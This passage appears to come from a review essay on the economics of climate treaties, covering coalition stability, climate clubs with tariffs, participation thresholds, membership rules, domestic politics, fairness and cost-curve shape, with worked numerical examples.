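He is more cautious about whether countries reach full cooperation at all. They do if there are only three of them, if they are impatient enough, or if every country prefers every version of the full agreement to anything smaller. Otherwise they might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. He shows that they can't do this on a fixed schedule but leaves open whether they could do it at random. Patience may even hurt, because a patient country loses little by holding out for a better share. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with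 Externalities*, had found in a different bargaining model that the outcome can be inefficient even when any set of coalitions would profit from merging.

### What would tell the two views apart

The theories predict different cuts by the remaining countries after one country leaves. The table shows these predictions for the 100 countries, which cut 10,000 units in total when all cooperate.

| What the others do after one exit | Total cuts | Payoff of the country that left |
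|---|---|---|
| Carry on as a group of 99 | 9,802 | 9,801.5 |
| Leave one by one until 79 remain | 6,262 | 6,261.5 |
| All act alone | 100 | 99.5 |

In Karp and Sakamoto's model, the 99 remaining countries carry on for one period and then reopen the talks, so a new negotiation soon after the exit would be a sign that the model applies.

The Kyoto Protocol went on to a second commitment period after Canada left, which fits the assumption behind small coalitions that the remaining members keep cooperating when one leaves. But Kyoto didn't bind the United States or China to any cuts, so it was never a broad, demanding agreement whose collapse a country would stay in to prevent. In Karp and Sakamoto's reading, the American rejection of Kyoto led to new talks and eventually to the Paris Agreement, much as countries in their model give up a weak agreement to try for a better one.

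Exits from weak treaties can't decide between the two views. Testing them would require a country to leave an agreement under which most of the world was already making large, costly cuts. Such exits may be rare even if the optimists are right, since a threat that deters countries from leaving doesn't have to be carried out.

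## The case that treaty rules can raise participation

The model that yields three members assumes a treaty with few rules. Members choose their cuts together, any country can join or leave when it likes, and a country that stays out loses only the cuts that others stop making. Negotiators can write other rules. Several economists who found that stable coalitions are small, Barrett and Carraro among them, later asked which rules would enlarge them. On this view, low participation is largely due to poor treaty design. Grabisch and colleagues list many of the proposals, including linking the treaty to other issues, requiring a minimum number of ratifications, signing regional agreements and setting modest targets.

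Any rule has to raise the joiner's gain to at least zero, and the increase needed depends on the cost of cutting. With 100 countries and the cost $q^2/2$, the last country to join full cooperation has a joiner's gain of −4,801.5, a loss almost as large as the 4,900.5 that full cooperation is worth to it. If each country instead cuts one unit or none at a cost ratio of 2.5, the last country's gain is only −1.5, while full cooperation is worth 97.5 to it. A small reward for members would be enough in the one-unit game but far too small in the other.

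### Research that only members share

Members can't keep clean air from outsiders, but they can withhold other benefits, which economists call club goods. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco proposed tying an unstable environmental treaty to a research agreement that is profitable and stable by itself. A country that leaves the treaty keeps the cleaner air but loses the shared research, so the research adds to its gain from joining. In 1998, Botteon and Carraro extended the idea to countries that differ from one another.

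Using shared research to reward members has a drawback. Members gain partly because cheaper production gives them an advantage over competitors, and that advantage shrinks as more countries share the technology. Carraro and Siniscalco note in their 1997 review that a member's payoff may therefore rise and then fall as the group grows. Beyond the peak, existing members would rather keep out some countries that want to join.

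It is also doubtful that members would withhold the research. *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) simulated an offer by the European Union, Japan and Russia to the United States, which had just rejected the Kyoto Protocol. All four would cut emissions and share research, and the United States would lose access to the research if it refused to cut. The simulation excluded emissions trading. This favoured linkage, because being able to buy permits would have made new technology less valuable to the countries. Even so, all four did better than under the existing arrangement only when membership improved their access to one another's knowledge by a fairly large amount.

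The threat also had to be credible, which it is only if the other three do better without American research than by sharing research with a United States that makes no cuts. Buchner and colleagues concluded that their results did not support using linkage to bring the United States back. The same problem is likely to recur, because a country large enough to be worth attracting often does research the others would miss.

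### Tariffs on outsiders

Treaty members can also withhold trade from countries that stay out. Barrett (1997) argues in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also sets a minimum number of participants. Every country then joins, so none restricts trade.

Nordhaus (2015) quantified the idea in *Climate Clubs*. Each member of his club keeps its domestic carbon price at or above a common target, and all members charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He preferred this uniform tariff to a duty on the carbon in imported goods, which would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

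His model divides the world into 15 regions, each with its own output, emissions and trade. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, that the target price is also $25 and that all other high-income countries have joined. The table gives the United States' annual payoff in billions of dollars.

| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Joiner's gain |
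|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff adds $52.3 billion to the United States' gain from joining. Only $15.6 billion of this is harm it avoids, and the other $36.7 billion is what it earns by taxing imports from countries that are still outside. Those earnings end once every country has joined, so only the threat of tariffs keeps the last country in. Nordhaus estimated that, with a 2% tariff, being the sole outsider would cost the United States $10 billion a year, a little more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving.

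Nordhaus tried 44 combinations of target price and tariff, always setting the target equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. He required a club to withstand any group of regions changing sides together, a stricter test than one country moving at a time. No region joined without a tariff.

| Target price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full gains from cooperation with a tariff of 3% or more |
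| $25 | 18% | Full gains from cooperation with a tariff of 3% or more |
| $50 | 36% | More than 90% of the gains with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Small gains except at the highest tariffs; never full membership |

At a target carbon price of $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than join. Doubling both the target and the damage roughly quadruples the net cost of joining, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. For the United States, the net cost would rise from $8.2 billion at $25 to about $33 billion at $50 and $131 billion at $100. At medium tariffs, so few regions joined at the $100 target that the average carbon price was lower than at the $50 target. Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, Canada joined in 88% of cases, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45%.

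Six of the 44 combinations had no stable club. With a $50 target and a 2% tariff, for instance, membership cycled among small groups averaging about three regions.

Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to the club so that the most committed countries can do more. Countries in the second tier must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. When a first-tier country raises its price, the second tier has to follow, so each tonne the first-tier country cuts brings further cuts elsewhere. The stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union. Worldwide cuts are four and a half times what countries would make on their own, but only a third of the efficient level.

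### Would members carry out the penalty?

Unlike the threat to stop cutting emissions, a small tariff doesn't hurt the countries that impose it. It lowers the price that foreign sellers receive, so members gain at the exporter's expense and have an incentive to impose it. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1%.

Outsiders have the same reason to retaliate, but Nordhaus assumed that countries would first amend trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because countries refrain from tariffs only when they expect others to do the same.

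Their model shows what retaliation does to the joiner's gain. Each of *N* identical countries saves *f* by not contributing to the public good, after allowing for the benefit of its own contribution. Free trade with one partner is worth *t* more than a tariff war with it. The *n*-th member gains free trade with the *n* − 1 existing members and loses it with the *N* − *n* countries still outside, so

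$$g(n) = t\,(2n - N - 1) - f.$$

This function falls as membership grows in the treaties without tariffs, but here it rises. Barrett and Dannenberg used five countries, *f* = 3 and two values of *t*.

| Country joining | Joiner's gain, *t* = 3 | Joiner's gain, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −15 | −7 |
| 2nd | −9 | −5 |
| 3rd | −3 | −3 |
| 4th | 3 | −1 |
| 5th | 9 | 1 |

A country wants to join once three others have if free trade is worth 3 per partner, but only once all four others have if it is worth 1. Full membership and no membership are both stable. The tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so a government that has no idea what the rest will do is safer staying out. If free trade is worth so little that $t(N-1)$ is less than *f*, nobody joins.

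A club with too few members can leave every country worse off than having no club. When *t* is 3 and the club has two members, each member gets 7 and each outsider gets 15, but each of the five countries would get 17 if they all traded freely and contributed nothing. The prospects are better without retaliation, because for some values of *t* a country gains by joining whatever the others do. Nordhaus found the stable clubs by computer search, which can't show whether real governments would have trouble reaching them.

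Countries also differ in how much a sanction hurts them. Eichner and Pethig's *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (2015) models a threatened embargo in a world with two kinds of country. The embargo stabilised an otherwise unstable global agreement for some parameter values, but for others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. Barrett himself came to doubt the use of trade restrictions to enforce climate treaties, warning in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

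### Technologies that pay once others adopt them

Some technologies become cheaper or more useful as they spread, so countries can gain from joining a treaty that promotes them, even without sanctions. Barrett argued in 2006 that treaties to develop and adopt breakthrough technologies would generally do no better than treaties to cut emissions, unless the technologies have such increasing returns.

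Suppose 100 countries can each adopt a clean technology, and each adoption brings every country a benefit of 1. The first adopter pays 2.5, and the cost to each adopter falls by 0.02 with every further adoption. A coalition of three is still stable, for the same reasons as at a constant cost ratio of 2.5. But once 76 countries have adopted, the cost is 1, equal to the benefit each country gets from its own adoption, and every remaining country then adopts in its own interest. When all 100 have adopted, the cost is 0.52 and no country gains by going back.

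A treaty therefore only has to raise the number of adopters from three to 76. Barrett and Dannenberg give oil tankers as a real example. MARPOL, an international agreement on pollution from ships, set a new technical standard for tankers. Coastal states had reason to bar tankers that didn't meet it, and as more ports did so, old ships became less useful to their owners.

### Entry into force

Most environmental treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them, which changes what a country can expect if it stays out. If the treaty among the 100 countries with cost $q^2/2$ takes effect only when all of them ratify, a country that refuses gets only 99.5, because there is no treaty. Its joiner's gain therefore rises from −4,801.5 to 4,900.5.

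If a treaty binds its signatories only when every government signs, free riding is impossible and the remaining problem is coordination. A government's signature achieves nothing if another government refuses, but signing is still safe because the treaty then binds no one. Each government can therefore sign without knowing what the others will do.

With a lower threshold, only some countries join. If the treaty takes effect with 50 ratifications, the fiftieth country gains 1,200.5 by joining, but a fifty-first would lose 1,200. So 50 of the 100 countries cooperate, and every country would prefer to be one of the 50 that stay out.

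A clause that brings the treaty into force only if all 100 countries ratify turns the collapse that Chander and Tulkens assumed into a legal rule, and it is open to the same objection. If one country stayed out, the other 99 would do far better to amend the clause and go ahead, and a country that foresees this will not ratify. With these payoffs, even two countries gain by going ahead, so no participation threshold is credible if the signatories can waive it.

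A minimum participation clause is more credible when combined with tariffs. In Barrett and Dannenberg's example with *t* = 3, the threshold is three of five countries. If only two sign, they would get 7 each by going ahead and 17 each by dropping the plan, so they would not want to waive the clause. If three sign, the other two gain by joining. Barrett's 1997 result needed both measures because tariffs address free riding, while the clause addresses coordination. The Montreal Protocol also combined trade sanctions with a minimum participation clause.

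States also have to agree on the threshold. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, let countries choose the clause before deciding whether to sign. They found that countries do choose to bind themselves this way, but the resulting treaty still includes only some of them. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* reports that requiring everyone would be efficient, yet a country with bargaining power may secure a rule that lets it stay out. The one-unit game with a cost ratio of 2.5 shows why a country would want this. If all 100 must sign, each gets 97.5, but under a threshold of 99, the one outsider gets 99 and each member gets 96.5.

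Thresholds can also give bargaining power to any state whose ratification is needed to reach them. Kyoto required ratification by 55 parties, including industrial countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Buchner and colleagues report that Russia used this position to win concessions at Marrakech in 2001, which weakened the treaty further.

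### Who decides on new members

The standard stability test assumes open membership, in which any country may join. Under exclusive membership, the existing members decide whom to admit. Under unanimity, a coalition forms only if every proposed member agrees, and in the strictest version it dissolves when any member leaves. Francis Bloch and Sang-Seung Yi developed the general theory of these rules in the 1990s, and Michael Finus and Bianca Rundshagen applied it to pollution treaties.

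An example with four countries, each with the cost $q^2/2$, is enough to show the difference. Each country starts with its own carbon market, countries may link their markets, and linked countries choose their cuts together.

| Linked markets | Total cuts | Payoff of each country | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Two pairs | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Three countries, one alone | 10 | 5.5 for the three, 9.5 for the one | 26 |
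| All four | 16 | 8 | 32 |

In an example with four countries, three have linked their markets and the fourth is alone. If any country may join any market, one of the three can raise its payoff from 5.5 to 6 by leaving to pair up with the fourth. The coalition then splits into two pairs, and the world is worse off. Under exclusive membership, the fourth country can refuse, and it would, because pairing up would cut its payoff from 9.5 to 6. A country that left the three would then have to go it alone and get 5.5, the same as staying, so the coalition holds together.

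It doesn't bring in the fourth country, which prefers 9.5 to the 8 it would get in a full agreement. The strict unanimity rule does, because if one departure dissolves the whole agreement, a country that leaves gets only 3.5, so all four stay. This again relies on the other three accepting 3.5 instead of 5.5 to honour the rule.

In Bloch's version of unanimity, countries propose coalitions in turn, a coalition forms if everyone invited accepts, and it can't change afterwards. With ten countries and the same costs, the first proposer forms a pair because it foresees that the other eight will then unite. They unite because, if one of them acted alone, the other seven would split into groups of two and five. Each member of the pair gets 66 and each member of the eight gets 36, and the world secures about 80% of the gain from cooperation, compared with 12% under a single open treaty of three.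 This result depends on the ban on later changes, because a member of the eight could otherwise raise its payoff from 36 to 53.5 by leaving while the other seven stayed together.

Closed membership doesn't always help. Yi found in 1997 that the right rule depends on how a coalition affects outsiders. If a coalition harms them, as a customs union can, each outsider wants to join, and open membership may bring in everyone. An agreement of all countries rarely forms under any of the rules when the coalition benefits outsiders, as emission cuts do.

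### Several agreements instead of one

If each treaty stays small, countries could form several. Nordhaus calculated that ten identical countries would form five pairs, each with a carbon price that reflects the damage to both members. The average price is then a fifth of the efficient level, compared with a tenth if all act alone. If countries that are indifferent between staying and leaving choose to stay, groups of three are stable. In a world of ten countries, three such groups and one country alone capture 36% of the gain from cooperation, three times as much as a single group of three. In a world of 100, 33 groups of three capture only 4%, compared with 0.12% for one group.

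Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, reached a similar conclusion with the payoffs that Barrett used in 1994, where benefits level off. They added the condition that no member of one agreement would want to switch to the other. Two agreements did far better than one when there were few countries and the damage was high. As they explained in a column on VoxEU, when there are many countries, one small coalition leaves almost as many outside as before, so a second coalition faces nearly the same problem as the first. When there are few countries, two coalitions can include most of them. Several treaties may therefore work better for regional problems such as acid rain than for climate change.

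In 2008, Barrett proposed an alternative to trade sanctions that would divide up the problem instead of the countries, with separate but linked agreements for different greenhouse gases.

### Asking for less

The last rule limits the treaty's ambition. In the basic model, each new member raises the target, which makes countries less willing to take part. Barrett argued in a 2002 paper on "consensus treaties" that a treaty asking a little of every country may achieve more than one asking a lot of a few. Finus and Maus made a similar argument in 2008, using a model in which members deliberately count only part of the damage they do to one another.

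In the example of 100 countries, suppose that each member of a treaty of *n* cuts a fraction λ of the *n* units that would be jointly best. The joiner's gain becomes

$$g(n) = \lambda(2n-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 n^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A smaller λ keeps this above zero for more members. The table shows the largest λ at which a treaty of each size is stable.

| Members | λ | Cut per member | World total | Share of gain captured |
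|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3.0 | 106 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 125 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 7.4% | 3.7 | 234 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.7 | 371 | 5.4% |

A treaty that requires 3.7 units from each country can keep all 100 as members, and it achieves about 45 times as much as the ambitious treaty of three. But 3.7 units is far below the 100 units each that would be best for everyone, and what each country in the treaty will do hardly changes with the number of members.

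The target must also fall when a country leaves. A country that quits the treaty of 100 saves 6.4 in costs. It loses 2.7 because of its own smaller cuts and another 3.7 because the other 99 each cut slightly less, so it just breaks even. If the others kept the same target, it would lose only 2.7 and would leave.

Countries would disagree about how modest the target price should be. With worldwide damage of $25 a tonne and a 5% tariff, Nordhaus calculated that South Africa would be best off with a target price of $9, China with $14, the United States with $28 and the European Union with $38. All 15 regions preferred a weak club to none, so there was room to bargain.

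Once a modest treaty has formed, its members are tempted to raise its target. Each of the 100 members gets 364 and would get 5,000 if they all agreed to cut 100 units. At every conference, some government could propose a higher target, and the members would have to reject it because they knew countries would then start leaving.

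## The case against treating states as single rational actors

Every model so far gives each country one payoff and a government that maximises it. Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, observed that virtually all work on such treaties makes this assumption. If it is wrong, that undermines the stability test, because a country has no single payoff to compare. Coal firms, farmers and ministers gain and lose different amounts from the same treaty, and a government weighs those gains and losses partly by who can keep it in office. American membership of the Paris Agreement has changed with the party in power, although the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions did not go up and down with it.

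Modellers reply that as long as domestic pressures lead a government to rank outcomes consistently, they can write that ranking as a payoff and apply the same stability test. The stable coalition size then depends on domestic politics, and in the models below it ranges from two countries to all of them.

### Two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of these pressures in 1988. He had noticed that governments at the 1978 Bonn summit agreed to policies they would not have adopted alone, but only because influential groups at home already wanted those policies. He argued that a negotiator sits at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with domestic groups. A country's win-set is the set of agreements its domestic groups would accept, and a deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators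 reached several tentative agreements, all of which failed at home. A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can hold out for better terms if parliament will reject most deals.

Putnam's two-level game explains why talks succeed or fail, but not how many of 100 countries will sign an agreement. Economists have added domestic politics to the participation game to predict that number.

### Lobbies

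In the model of Marchiori and colleagues, each government cares about national welfare and about money from two lobbies, whose payments depend on how much the country emits. The business lobby has a stake in the benefits of emitting, and the environmental lobby in the damage. Without the lobbies, the game is the familiar one with cost $q^2/2$, in which three countries sign.

Joining the treaty now raises what the government can collect. A member has to emit less, so the business lobby stands to lose more if it does not pay, and it offers more. Let *b* be the strength of the business lobby, meaning its stake multiplied by how much the government values a dollar of contributions relative to a dollar of national welfare, and let *d* be the same for the environmental lobby. The model's payoffs imply that the stable size is the largest whole number not above

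$$\frac{4(1+d+d^2)}{(1+d)^2(1-b-b^2)} - 1.$$

Once *b* reaches about 0.62, all countries join, however many there are.

Marchiori and colleagues then let the lobbies pay for the decision to join instead. The stable size becomes the largest whole number not above

$$\frac{4(1+d)}{1+b} - 1,$$

so a stronger business lobby now shrinks the coalition. The table compares the two cases for 100 countries with *d* = 0.5. Without lobbies, total cuts are 106.

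| Strength of business lobby | Members, lobbying on emissions | Total cuts | Members, lobbying on joining | Total cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 153 | 5 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 127 | 3 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 210 | 3 | 106 |
| 0.6 | 76 | 5,438 | 2 | 102 |
| 0.62 | 100 | 9,259 | 2 | 102 |

The large coalitions form only if the government commits to the treaty before the business lobby makes an offer, and the lobby then pays. A lobby that foresaw this would spend its money earlier, to keep the government out. Marchiori and colleagues did not solve the case in which lobbies spend money at both stages, but firms with a lot to lose have little reason to wait, so the smaller coalition sizes look like the better guide.

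*National political pressure groups and the stability of international environmental agreements* points out that a lobby in one member state can also affect what the other members do, because members choose their cuts jointly. A lobby in a country outside the agreement affects only that country's cuts.

### Ratification

The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force because enough countries had to ratify it first. Köke and Lange (2017), in *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints*, model negotiators who don't know what the decisive voter at home will accept. In an earlier draft, *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty* (2013), negotiators choose how much each member must cut and how many countries must ratify before the treaty takes effect. A country ratifies only if the treaty would fail without it, since otherwise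 it would rather free-ride.

Suppose that *r* countries must ratify a treaty and that each must then cut *q* units at a cost of $q^2/2$. If a unit of cuts is worth one to the negotiator, the decisive voter approves when it is worth at least $(q+1)/(2r)$ to that voter. For full cooperation among 100 countries, the threshold is 0.505, so a voter who cares just over half as much as the negotiator would approve. The same voter would reject a treaty among three countries, where the threshold is 0.67.

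A little uncertainty about ratification makes negotiators ask for smaller cuts to improve the odds of approval. When uncertainty is very large, a smaller target hardly changes the odds, so they return to the target they prefer. Uncertainty also affects how many ratifications a treaty should require. If each of 100 countries has a 95% chance of approving, independently of the rest, all 100 approve only about 0.6% of the time, while at least 90 approve about 99% of the time. If the same events sway voters everywhere, so that countries approve or reject together, requiring every country to ratify does not reduce the treaty's chance of taking effect.

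In the published version, Köke and Lange concluded that more countries would join the negotiations than most coalition models predict, and that ratification constraints can increase the welfare gains from stable agreements. Judging by their set-up, this is probably because smaller targets reduce the temptation to stay away, and because each extra negotiating country helps protect against a failed ratification vote in another. Some of those countries will then fail to ratify, so the number of members rises by less than the number of negotiators.

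### Governments that may lose office

Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, examine governments that use treaties to win elections. A green and a brown party compete for office in a country that has signed a treaty with a penalty for breaking it. Suppose complying costs the green party 2, the median voter 5 and the brown party 8. With a penalty of 10, either party would comply, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one of them. With a penalty of 6, only the green party would comply, and the median voter votes green because complying costs them less than the penalty. With a penalty of 4, still only the green party would comply, but the median voter now prefers the penalty and votes brown.

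Either party can write a treaty that helps it win re-election, but the treaty will be weak because a change of government may end compliance. Battaglini and Harstad found that incumbents who care enough about re-election always choose a weak treaty if they sign one, even though a strong one would be better for society. They sometimes sign when having no treaty would be best. They also promise larger cuts than they otherwise would, to make up for the chance that the cuts won't be made. The basic model has only two countries, so it does not predict a stable coalition size, but it implies that governments will sign more treaties and comply with fewer of them.

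Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, find a larger stable coalition. The politicians in their model want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while they hold office. A treaty can also bind future governments, which adds to the gain from joining. The effect is strongest where politics is unstable and polarised, because a government that expects to lose power has more reason to bind its successor. Spycher also models elections and polarisation, but uses them to explain why climate cooperation has achieved so little. A treaty binds a successor only if leaving is difficult, and Kyoto let Canada leave on a year's notice.

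### Is free riding the wrong diagnosis?

These models change the payoffs but keep free riding as the main obstacle. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the main conflict over climate policy is instead within countries, between groups that would gain from it and groups that would lose. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found that the strongest claims about free riding lacked support in many important cases. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did or whether a treaty against free riding was in force. They also found that even the milder claims explained the evidence no better than domestic conflict did.

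The finding that governments act regardless of others is less damaging to the theory than it looks, because the simplest treaty model predicts this behavior when no effective treaty exists. In that model, a country outside the treaty cuts one unit whatever the others do, because each unit is always worth the same to it. The finding does count against some versions of the free-rider story that, unlike the basic model, assume governments hold back because others do.

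The basic model also explains why countries cut far less alone than they would together, which domestic conflict can't fully explain. In the example of 100 countries, each would cut one unit on its own and 100 units if all cooperated. Pressure from coal companies may explain why a government cuts nothing instead of one unit. But the government would forgo the other 99 units even without that pressure, because nearly all the benefit of those cuts goes to foreigners, who have no vote.

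The critics' point is stronger as practical advice. If domestic opponents block even the cuts that would pay for themselves at home, a treaty that deters free riders addresses a problem the country hasn't reached yet. It is also unclear from the record what motivates governments. Peter Kent complained that Kyoto didn't cover the United States or China, which sounds like a worry about free riding, but a government that wanted to protect its oil industry could have said the same. A better test would be to find countries where the domestic balance of power stayed the same while their partners' policies changed sharply.

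### Fairness and reciprocity

Governments might also care about how other countries fare. Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, uses a formula that economists devised to explain why people in experiments contribute more than selfish players would. A country puts some weight on its own payoff, some on the payoff of the worst-off country and some on the world total. In the game where each country cuts one unit or none, let ε be the weight on the world total and λ the weight on the country's own payoff. The stable size is then

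$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda c}{1 + \varepsilon\,(N-1-c)} \right\rceil.$$

The table uses 100 countries and a cost ratio of 50.5, with no special weight on the worst-off country.

| Weight on world total | Stable size | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 2,524.5 |
| 1% | 34 | 1,683 |
| 10% | 8 | 396 |
| Just over 50% | All cut, no treaty needed | 4,950 |

The stable coalition is smaller when countries care about the world as well as themselves. A member stays because the others would stop cutting if it left. Less selfish countries would keep cutting with fewer partners, so leaving is safer. Kolstad considered this good news, since a smaller group is enough to get started and governments have other ways to hold a larger one together. In the model, though, the gain from the coalition shrinks as countries become less selfish, until they care enough to cut alone. When cuts are cheap, they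 need very little concern to do so. At a cost ratio of 2.5, a weight of about 1.5% on the world total is enough.

A dislike of inequality has the opposite effect. Andreas Lange and Carsten Vogt brought a preference for equity into treaty models in 2003, using a theory in which players want a payoff close to the average. A similar theory by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt is easier to work with. Suppose that a government counts each dollar it has above the average of the other countries as a loss of some fraction of a dollar. At a cost ratio of 2.5, a country that leaves full cooperation gets 99 instead of 97.5, but is then 2.5 ahead of every other country. It stays if the fraction is at least 0.6, and in general if it is at least $1 - 1/c$. All 100 countries can then remain members. According to Kolstad, Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl found in 2009 that people with such preferences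 can form an agreement that includes all players.

Karine Nyborg (2018) studies reciprocal negotiators, who repay kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. Reciprocity can support either high or low participation. Suppose that repaying the others by cutting emissions is worth 3 to a government when all of them cut, −3 when none do, and proportionate amounts in between. At a cost ratio of 2.5, a government loses 1.5 by cutting before reciprocity is counted, so it cuts once at least 75 of the other 99 do. Everyone cutting and nobody cutting are both stable, and a coalition of three would be too small to persuade any other government to cut.

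Kolstad acknowledged that applying findings about individuals to countries carries some risk. He cited a survey in which people involved in climate negotiations expressed a strong preference for equity, but cautioned that their countries might not share it. Delegates take instructions from their finance ministries even if they personally value fairness.

### One treaty or many

Robert Keohane and David Victor object to the models' focus on a single agreement, rather than to their assumptions about how states make decisions. In 2011 they described climate governance as a regime complex, a loose set of institutions with no single one in charge, including the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol, development banks and small clubs of states. They thought this arrangement could adapt better than one comprehensive treaty, because governments can move ahead on one issue while stuck on another.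 On this view, counting the members of a single agreement misses most of the cooperation.

Gilligan (2004) showed that admitting more states makes a treaty shallower when all members must set their policy at the same level. A treaty that allows different levels can add reluctant states without diluting what the others do. Membership counts can also mislead because states differ in size. When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, its members were only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

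Modellers can accept all this and still expect too little cooperation, since even 33 groups of three capture only 4% of the gain available to 100 countries. Splitting one agreement into several doesn't change what a country saves by staying out of them all. The regime complex helps most where its parts offer something that outsiders can't get, such as loans or market access.

### What a better model would have to predict

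Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries, and that more than three-quarters have over five. These figures aren't enough to refute the simple model, which treats each state as a single rational actor, because it allows large treaties that ask for little. If its critics are right, a better model must predict when countries join and leave. In the simple model, a country changes its mind only if costs, benefits or other countries' membership change. In a model that includes domestic politics, it could join after one election and leave after the next even if none of those changed. Its chances of joining would also rise and fall with the size of industries that profit from cutting emissions.

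The better model must also separate signing a treaty from cutting emissions. In the simple model, a country that becomes the third member triples its cuts, from one unit to three. But if governments sign to win elections, and adopt policies for domestic reasons whether or not they have signed, joining a treaty would change a country's emissions much less than that, and perhaps not at all.

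## Does the result depend on the shape of costs and benefits?

Virtually all the treaty models that Karp and Simon surveyed in 2012 used particular formulas, because the general game is hard to solve. In every formula, the marginal cost of cutting emissions (the cost of one more unit) was convex, meaning that it rose at a steady or quickening pace. Standard theory requires only that total cost be convex, meaning that each unit costs at least as much as the one before. Karp and Simon solved the game without choosing a formula and found that agreements stay small if marginal cost is convex but can be any size if only total cost must be.

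### The joiner's gain for any cost curve

Suppose again that each unit of cuts brings every country a benefit of one. Let $q_f$ be what an outsider cuts and $q_n$ what each member cuts when there are *n* members. The two steps of joining can then be written for any cost curve. In matching the existing members' cuts, a newcomer loses

$$U(n) = C(q_{n-1}) - C(q_f) - (q_{n-1} - q_f).$$

From the cuts that the enlarged coalition then adds, it gains

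$$R(n) = n\,(q_n - q_{n-1}) - \left[C(q_n) - C(q_{n-1})\right].$$

The joiner's gain $g(n)$ is $R(n) - U(n)$, which simplifies to one expression. Let $S(p)$ be the number of units a country would cut if it earned *p* for each, as it would under a carbon price of *p*. An outsider cuts $S(1)$, each of *n* members cuts $S(n)$, and

$$g(n) = \int_1^n S(p)\,dp - (n-1)\,S(n-1).$$

Dividing by *n* − 1 shows that the *n*-th country joins if the average cut over all prices from 1 to *n* is at least as large as the cut at a price of *n* − 1. With the cost $q^2/2$, a country cuts *p* units at a price of *p*, so the average is (*n* + 1)/2. This is at least *n* − 1 only when *n* ≤ 3, so three countries sign.

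Karp and Simon first show that if marginal cost is convex, a stable agreement has at most three members, or at most two if marginal cost keeps getting steeper. This holds however large the gain from cooperation is, provided that benefits are linear and the first unit is cheap enough for outsiders to cut something on their own. The limit follows from the test above. With convex marginal cost, each rise in the price brings no more extra cuts than the last, so the average cut is at most the cut at the middle price, (*n* + 1)/2. With more than three members, the middle price is below *n* − 1, so the average is less than the cut at *n* − 1 and the agreement fails the test.

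Their second result is that if the only requirement is that total cost be convex, an agreement of any size up to *N* can be stable under some cost curve. Such an agreement can capture up to 100% of the gain from cooperation, even when that gain is large.

### A cost curve that flattens

One of Karp and Simon's examples takes the usual cost $q^2/2$ and flattens the marginal cost curve beyond a certain point. With 100 countries, marginal cost is unchanged for the first 99 units and then rises only 1/9,604 as fast, so each country can cut another 9,604 units at a cost of between 99 and 100 per unit.

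If all 100 countries sign, each cuts 9,703 units and gets 9,801.5 after costs. If one leaves, the other 99 together value a unit at only 99, which is less than it costs on the flat stretch, so each cuts only 99 units. World cuts drop from 970,300 units to 9,802. The country that left still gets 9,801.5, so it gains nothing by leaving. The full agreement captures the whole gain from cooperation, 970,200, which is about twice the gain with the original curve. An agreement of three is also still stable.

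Karp and Simon also worked out the smallest cost reduction that makes an agreement of a given size stable. It applies only to the units before the last one that members would cut if the agreement had one country fewer. Making that last unit cheaper too would lead the smaller group to cut more, which would make leaving more attractive. For an agreement of all 100 countries, one such reduction lowers the marginal cost of about 98 units per country to exactly one, which equals the country's own benefit from cutting each unit. Karp and Simon assume that an outsider who is indifferent about those units doesn't cut them. If the units were slightly cheaper, every country would cut them without a treaty, and the treaty would add almost nothing.

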